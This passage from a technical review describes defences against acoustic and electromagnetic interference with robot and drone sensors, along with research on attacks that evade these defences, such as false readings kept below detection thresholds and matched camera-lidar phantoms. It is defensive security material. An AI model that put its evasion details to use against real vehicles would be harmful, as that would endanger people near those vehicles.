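Random delays can handle several resonances if their range contains a whole number of cycles of each. With resonances at 2,000 and 3,000 Hz, a range of 1 millisecond contains two cycles of the first and three of the second. Trippel and colleagues give the range as 1 divided by the least common multiple of the frequencies. This appears to be a slip, because the result here is a sixth of a millisecond, less than one cycle of either resonance.

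A software update can add either method, but only where software controls the converter. Many motion sensors have an on-chip converter that takes readings at its own rate, so the manufacturer would have to build the change into a new chip.

### Spare sensors that fail together

A second sensor protects a robot only if the same event doesn't disturb both. If each of two sensors fails in one mission out of 1,000, and the failures are independent, both fail in one mission out of a million. Failures in two gyroscopes of the same model on the same board aren't independent, because the gyroscopes have the same resonant frequency, are shaken by the same board and use the same power supply.

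Functional-safety standards, which set rules for equipment whose failure could hurt people, call this a *common-cause failure*. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, describes a way to estimate it with a factor β, the share of a sensor's failures that also affect the other one. If each sensor fails with probability p, the probability that both fail is about

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

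If each sensor has a one in 1,000 chance of failing during a mission (p) and 5% of failures affect both sensors (β), both fail in about 51 missions per million, about 50 times as often as if they failed independently. For a deliberate tone that matches the resonant frequencies of both gyroscopes, β is close to 1, however rarely accidental failures affect both.

The 2015 edition of ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety controls of machinery, scores designs with duplicate channels on a checklist and requires at least 65 points out of 100. The points include 25 for protection against electromagnetic interference and contamination, 20 for using different technologies or physical principles, 15 for separating the signal paths and 10 for resistance to other influences such as temperature, shock and vibration. A machine with two identical gyroscopes could miss the points for different technologies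 and for resistance to vibration and still score 70, so a passing score doesn't rule out that one sound could disturb both sensors.

A builder can make redundant sensors more independent by checking what each pair shares. Different gyroscope models usually have different resonances. Separate boards reduce shared vibration. Separate regulators with good filters reduce shared supply noise, which matters because interference on a cable can spread to every redundant sensor, as Xiao and colleagues warn. They also note that adding a second IMU to a drone requires changes to both the circuit board and the flight software.

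One proposed defense is to put several transducers with different resonances inside one accelerometer, so that at least one keeps working during an attack. Its proposers have not built such a sensor. It could work against a single tone, because a lightly damped transducer hardly responds to a tone 10% away from its resonance.

The sensor would need at least three transducers to take a majority, because if two disagreed, there would be no way to tell which was right. The transducers must also have different resonances. Khazaaleh and colleagues found that many gyroscopes already contain a second, identical mass to cancel unwanted vibration but remain vulnerable to ultrasound. Even with different resonances, an attacker could play several tones at once, and a shared power supply would expose all the transducers to the same electrical noise.

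### What protection costs, and what datasheets leave out

Xiao and colleagues rate each defence on its cost, its effect on normal use and the upkeep it needs. They rate redundant sensors high on all three, shielding medium on all three, and randomising the output low on cost and upkeep but medium on its effect on use. These ratings are expert judgements, not measured prices, but they help explain why a cheap robot may have one unshielded IMU.

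The physical drawbacks of shielding depend on the robot. A copper sheet 0.1 mm thick and 100 cm² in area weighs about 9 grams, which hardly matters on a factory arm but may matter on a small drone. Sensor sensitivity is a harder trade-off because a more sensitive sensor can detect weaker signals in low-power devices, but weaker interference can also disturb it.

Xiao and colleagues propose that when it is too late to redesign a sensor, its manufacturer should at least disclose known couplings in the datasheet. A robot builder could then choose a different part or plan a shield before laying out the board. An attacker would learn little from a published resonant frequency that they couldn't learn by testing the same model, and some gyroscope datasheets already list it.

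A useful entry would give the kind of signal, the affected frequency range, the size of the error and the test conditions. It would also need to identify the production batch, because sensors of the same model don't always resonate at the same frequency.

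## Detecting a false reading and recovering from it

Shields and filters weaken unwanted signals but seldom remove them completely, and they are hard to add to a robot already in use. Software can also check whether a reading is plausible before the robot acts on it, by comparing it with, for example, a prediction or a second sensor's reading. If the reading fails the check, the robot needs a safe way to carry on or stop.

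### Predicting the next reading

When a drone receives a command to roll, its weight, shape and control software determine how it should respond. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles*, call this relation a *control invariant* and describe it with two equations:

x′ = Ax + Bu

y = Cx + Du

Here u is the target, such as a roll angle, x is the vehicle's current state, x′ is its state one step later, and y is the predicted reading. A computer finds the values of A, B, C and D that best fit recordings of a few normal flights.

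The difference between the measured and predicted readings is the *residual*. To avoid raising an alarm at a brief gust, the software adds up the residuals over a short window and raises an alarm only if the total passes a threshold. Choi and colleagues based the window's length on the longest delay between the model and the vehicle in normal flights, and the threshold on the model's largest error within such a window. For the roll angle of one four-rotor drone, this gave a window of 2.6 seconds and a threshold of 91 degrees.

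In tests on 11 drones and ground vehicles, the method detected false sensor readings, false motor signals and corrupted controller settings, with no false alarms in normal operation. It needed no new hardware and added less than 2.3% to the running time. However, a manoeuvre or a storm unlike anything in the recorded flights would also set off the alarm.

A check of this kind can miss slow errors because feedback hides them. The controller turns the robot against a false rotation until the gyroscope's reading is close to the target, so a prediction based on the target will match the reading almost perfectly. A check for slow errors should therefore start from the motor commands, which show a turn that is missing from the gyroscope's reading.

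Choi and colleagues also used linear equations, but a real drone's motion is nonlinear. A drone that tilts by an angle θ and holds its height accelerates sideways at g tan θ, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A linear model uses gθ instead, which is 1% too low at 10 degrees and 13% too low at 35 degrees. The threshold has to be high enough to allow for such errors. *SAVIOR* (Quinonez et al., 2020) uses nonlinear equations to make the predictions more accurate. But SAVIOR relies on the IMU to detect false satellite positions, so if sound disturbs the IMU, it is hard to tell which sensor is wrong.

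### Errors that stay below the threshold

Suppose a wheeled robot steers by its gyroscope and compares the gyroscope once a second with the turn its wheel commands should produce. Wheel slip and noise give the residual a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees per second. Interference then adds a constant 1 degree per second to the gyroscope's reading, and the robot's heading drifts at that rate. If the random errors are independent from one second to the next, the choice of threshold has these effects:

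| Threshold (degrees per second) | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect the interference | Heading error by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 22 seconds | 2 seconds | 2° |
| 1.5 | 6 minutes | 6 seconds | 6° |
| 2.0 | 4.4 hours | 44 seconds | 44° |
| 2.5 | 20 days | 12 minutes | 740° |

Averaging the residual over 25 seconds improves the trade-off because it reduces the random part to 0.1 degrees per second. With a threshold of 0.4, false alarms come about once every four and a half days, and the robot detects the same interference within the first 25 seconds. But a smaller false rotation of 0.1 degrees per second would still go undetected for about five hours on average. By then the heading would have drifted five full turns, unless a compass or another sensor corrected it.

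An attacker who knows about the check can exploit this gap. *Out of Control* (Dash, Karimibiuki and Pattabiraman, 2019) tested such attacks in simulators and on a real drone and rover protected by control models. The models failed to detect the attacks, which could crash a vehicle or take it far off course. An expanded version, *Stealthy Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles Protected by Control-based Intrusion Detection Techniques* (2020), reached the same conclusion.

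Choi and colleagues assumed an attacker who lacks at least one of the vehicle's physical details, its controller settings and its current commands. The later results show that the check is weak against an attacker who has all three. They don't show that sound or radio waves could produce false readings precise enough to stay below the threshold.

### Circuits that should stay silent

A *dummy circuit* picks up interference much as the sensor's circuit does, but it doesn't respond to the quantity the sensor measures. Any voltage in it beyond normal noise is therefore a sign of interference. Suppose a sensor's output is 500 millivolts, 40 of which come from a radio wave, and the dummy picks up 38. If the alarm threshold is 10 millivolts, the software detects the interference and can subtract the 38 millivolts from the sensor's output, which leaves an error of 2 millivolts.

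*Transduction Shield*, by Tu, Tida and colleagues (2021), uses an auxiliary channel of this kind to detect electromagnetic interference and correct its effects. According to Zhang, Yang and colleagues, such methods suit simple analogue sensors, such as thermometers and microphones. Small differences between the two circuits can cause false alarms or missed attacks, and duplicating a camera's millions of pixels is impractical.

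Another test is to switch the sensor off for a moment. Any signal that remains came from somewhere else. In 2020, Zhang and Rasmussen proposed a related method that gives the sensor's signal a secret pattern and checks that the pattern arrives intact. Suppose the sensor is off half the time, at moments chosen at random, and an attacker injects a signal at 20 separate moments. The attack escapes notice only if the sensor is on at all 20, and the chance of that is (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. Knowing the method doesn't help an attacker who doesn't know the pattern.

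This test works on interference that enters the wiring, but it can miss a false signal that enters through the transducer. A laser that warms a microphone's diaphragm makes it move as a voice would. If the microphone is off, neither the laser nor a voice produces a voltage, so the test can't tell them apart. Switching off a drone's only gyroscope is also impractical, because its vibrating mass needs time to restart.

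*Ripple*, by Rezaee, Köhler and Rasmussen (2025), protects a drone's temperature sensors with software alone. It relies on unpredictable changes in the path of the radio signal that causes the false reading. The signal reaches the drone both directly and by reflection, and these waves strengthen each other in some places and cancel in others. At 1 gigahertz, the places where they cancel can be about 15 centimetres apart, so a drone flying at 1 metre per second passes several every second. The false part of the temperature reading then fluctuates much faster than a real temperature could. A drone standing still on the ground would experience fewer such changes.

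### Covered pixels in a camera

Many image sensors already have pixels under an opaque cover at the edge of the chip, which should always be dark. The camera uses these *optically black pixels* to set its black level. They don't respond to the scene, but interference that changes a row of the picture also changes the covered pixels in that row.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues used these pixels to detect electromagnetic interference. For each frame, their software calculates the standard deviation of the covered pixels' values and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold. Across their tests, the standard deviation averaged 1.5 without interference and 40.4 with it. The thresholds for the four camera chips they tested were between 3.0 and 5.8.

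Each threshold was chosen so that the share of disturbed frames it missed equalled the share of clean frames it wrongly flagged. This *equal error rate* was between 0.9% and 4.2%, depending on the chip. On the chip studied most, it was 2.7%, and a randomly chosen disturbed frame would have a higher standard deviation than a randomly chosen clean one 99.6% of the time.

An error rate of 2.7% still produces nearly one false alarm a second at 30 frames per second, so the researchers suggest taking a majority vote over several frames. If a robot acted only when at least three frames in a block of five triggered an alarm, false alarms would fall to about one every 15 minutes, provided the errors were independent.

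The researchers calculate that an attacker's chance of escaping detection for 30 frames in a row is 0.027³⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁷. This also assumes that errors are independent from frame to frame. But interference too weak to trigger the alarm in one frame will probably be too weak in the next, so the true chance could be much higher.

The check takes 0.000135 seconds per frame on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. That is 0.4% of the time available at 30 frames per second. A neural network was almost perfectly accurate but took 0.1 to 0.2 seconds per frame, too long to keep up with the camera.

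The method also worked at chip temperatures from 14 to 50 °C and with cables up to a metre long. At powers below 2 watts, the stripes in the picture were barely noticeable, but the covered pixels still revealed the interference. With the antenna 20 centimetres away, the covered pixels did not change measurably and the picture had no visible stripes.

All these tests took place in a laboratory. Most manufacturers don't let users read the covered pixels, so the researchers covered ordinary ones instead. A manufacturer would have to add the check to the camera's own software or give users access to the covered pixels' values. The researchers estimated an attacker's chance of avoiding detection, but they had no systematic way to search for interference that would alter the picture without triggering the alarm. The check also can't detect blur from a stabiliser acting on false readings, because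 the covered pixels stay dark however the picture moves.

### When camera and lidar agree

A second kind of sensor can reveal errors that the first can't detect on its own. If radio interference adds a false car to a lidar's data, the camera should still show an empty road at that spot. Software can compare the two by projecting the lidar's bounding box onto the camera image and calculating its overlap (intersection over union, or IoU) with the camera's bounding box. An overlap below a set minimum counts as disagreement.

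Sensors can disagree without any interference. A camera can see a glass door that a lidar misses, and a lidar can detect a pedestrian in the dark when a camera can't. Disagreement also doesn't show which sensor is wrong, so the robot may need a third source of evidence, such as radar or the object's position in earlier frames.

Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, tested false data that make the camera and lidar agree. In each of 400 recorded road scenes, they inserted a picture of a car or pedestrian, with matching lidar points, 20 to 40 metres ahead. A trial succeeded if the detector reported the right kind of object at the chosen place with a confidence above 0.5. This happened in 176 of the 200 scenes with false cars and 166 of the 200 with false pedestrians, for a total of 342 (85.5%).

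The inserted data represented two physical attacks, an infrared pattern projected onto a surface for the camera and false returns for the lidar. Both sensors can receive such signals as ordinary input, so filtering out-of-range signals wouldn't necessarily help. But Khan and Hasan didn't build the equipment to carry out these attacks. A real attacker would have to place both false objects at the same spot within about a tenth of a second and keep them aligned while the car moved.

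The experiment is weak evidence about how much the camera data mattered. The object detector, PointPillars, was originally designed for lidar data alone, and the paper doesn't report how often false lidar points succeeded without the matching picture. Regardless of that figure, a test for disagreement between the sensors can't detect false data if both deliver consistent versions of it.

Researchers had already used a single 3D-printed object to mislead a camera and a lidar at the same time. In *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security*, a review of 48 studies, Khan, Islam and Hasan found that few attacks targeted sensors in combination and that defences rarely considered whether the sensors agreed.

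### Rebuilding the motion signal

A drone that detects a false reading must also recover from it to stay in the air. In *Un-Rocking Drones*, Jeong and colleagues tried to remove the effect of sound from motion-sensor readings so that a drone could finish its flight. Irregular sampling had spread the false vibration into the frequencies of real movement, and none of the three standard filters they tried prevented crashes.

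They used a *denoising autoencoder* instead, a neural network that compresses about a second of readings into a smaller set of numbers and then reconstructs the signal from them. They trained it on pairs of disturbed and clean readings from simulated flights to reproduce the clean version from the disturbed one. The table gives the standard deviation of the error before and after recovery, for one axis of each sensor.

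| Test | Accelerometer error (m/s²) | Gyroscope error (degrees per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated flight and disturbance | 56.6 → 0.3 | 162 → 0.7 |
| Readings from a real flight, simulated disturbance | 56.6 → 4.1 | 162 → 5.7 |
| Real sound, stationary circuit board | 2.4 → 0.9 | 84 → 1.4 |
| Real sound, flying drone | not tested | 41 → 2.5 |

In simulation, the smallest errors that crashed both drone models were about 35 m/s² for the accelerometer and 81 degrees per second for the gyroscope. The errors in the recovered readings were all well below these limits. Recovery was less accurate on real flight data than in simulation, and under real sound it removed only about 60% of the accelerometer's error.

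The results in the table come from readings processed after they were recorded. In flight, the recovered signal must also arrive in time. The simulated drone tolerated a delay of 2.8 seconds in its accelerometer readings but only 24 milliseconds in its gyroscope readings. In a simulation with a real flight-control board, drones visited every point on their route when they used recovered accelerometer readings but crashed when they used recovered gyroscope readings. Sending data between the board and the computer that ran the network took 30 milliseconds, and that delay made the drones unstable even with clean gyroscope readings. A processor on the drone might solve this problem, but the researchers didn't test one.

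They assumed an attacker who knew the drone's design and sensors, and varied the frequency and strength of the simulated disturbance to see whether it could evade the recovery. The largest remaining gyroscope error was about 22 degrees per second, well below the level that caused crashes. But they didn't test a disturbance optimised against the network. The method also relies on the false signal looking like noise, so these results may not apply to the smooth false rotation that Gao and colleagues produced in a stationary sensor.

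The more recent *On Adversarial Attacks In Acoustic Drone Localization* (2025) studies recovery in software that locates a drone from sound. Its recovery algorithm markedly reduced the effect of input changes optimised to mislead the software. This is little evidence that recovery would work for gyroscopes, whose readings a drone needs within milliseconds.

### Flying without the disturbed sensor

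A drone can also ignore the affected sensor and use a substitute. Jeong and colleagues did this to obtain clean readings for comparison. Their drone carried two IMUs whose gyroscopes had different resonances, and it stayed in the air using one IMU while a loudspeaker disturbed the other's gyroscope. They chose the working IMU in advance, so the test didn't show that the drone could detect the problem and switch by itself. The two accelerometers had similar resonances and both responded to the sound, which again shows why spare sensors need to be independent.

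If the drone has no working spare, software can estimate the missing reading from the motor commands and the remaining sensors. According to Jeong and colleagues, earlier methods of this kind worked for only a few seconds. Small errors in the estimate have a growing effect over time, as a constant false reading does. Ignoring air resistance, an error of 0.5 degrees per second makes the drone drift nearly 2 metres sideways in 5 seconds and about 14 metres in 10. A few seconds may be enough to land from a low height or outlast a short burst of sound, but not to complete a delivery.

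### When stopping is safe

A wheeled robot travelling at 2 metres per second can stop within a metre if it brakes at 2 metres per second squared. Once stopped on level ground, it needs no sensors to stay in place, so stopping is usually a good response to an alarm. Exceptions include a robot that balances on two wheels and a vehicle in fast traffic.

A drone that switches off its motors at a height of 10 metres hits the ground after 1.4 seconds at about 50 kilometres per hour. Even hovering requires active control. Zhang, Luo and colleagues explain that drones depend heavily on IMU data for rapid stabilisation, and the software that does this runs hundreds of times a second.

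The right response therefore depends on which sensor has failed. If interference affects only the tracking camera, the drone can ignore the picture and hover. If it loses its satellite position, it can use its IMU and barometer to descend slowly, although wind may carry it sideways. If it loses its only gyroscope, it has to land within the few seconds that an estimate remains usable.

A robot hand holding a load has a similar problem, because letting go is itself a dangerous movement. To hold an object of mass m between two fingers, each finger must press with a force of at least

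F = mg/(2μ)

where μ is the coefficient of friction. For a half-kilogram bottle and a coefficient of 0.5, this is about 4.9 newtons per finger. If the touch sensor becomes unreliable, the controller can stop adjusting the grip, use the joint encoders to keep the fingers where they are, and lower the bottle on to a surface. Cutting the power could release the bottle unless a brake or suitable gearing holds the fingers in place. If the hand is gripping a person, however, it should open.

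The alarm threshold should also depend on the consequences of stopping. A false alarm may delay a warehouse robot by only a few seconds, so its designer can choose a low threshold. An unnecessary landing could destroy a drone over water, so its designer might require a second check to confirm the alarm before the drone descends. An attacker who can't steer a robot may still be able to stop it by triggering the alarm on purpose.
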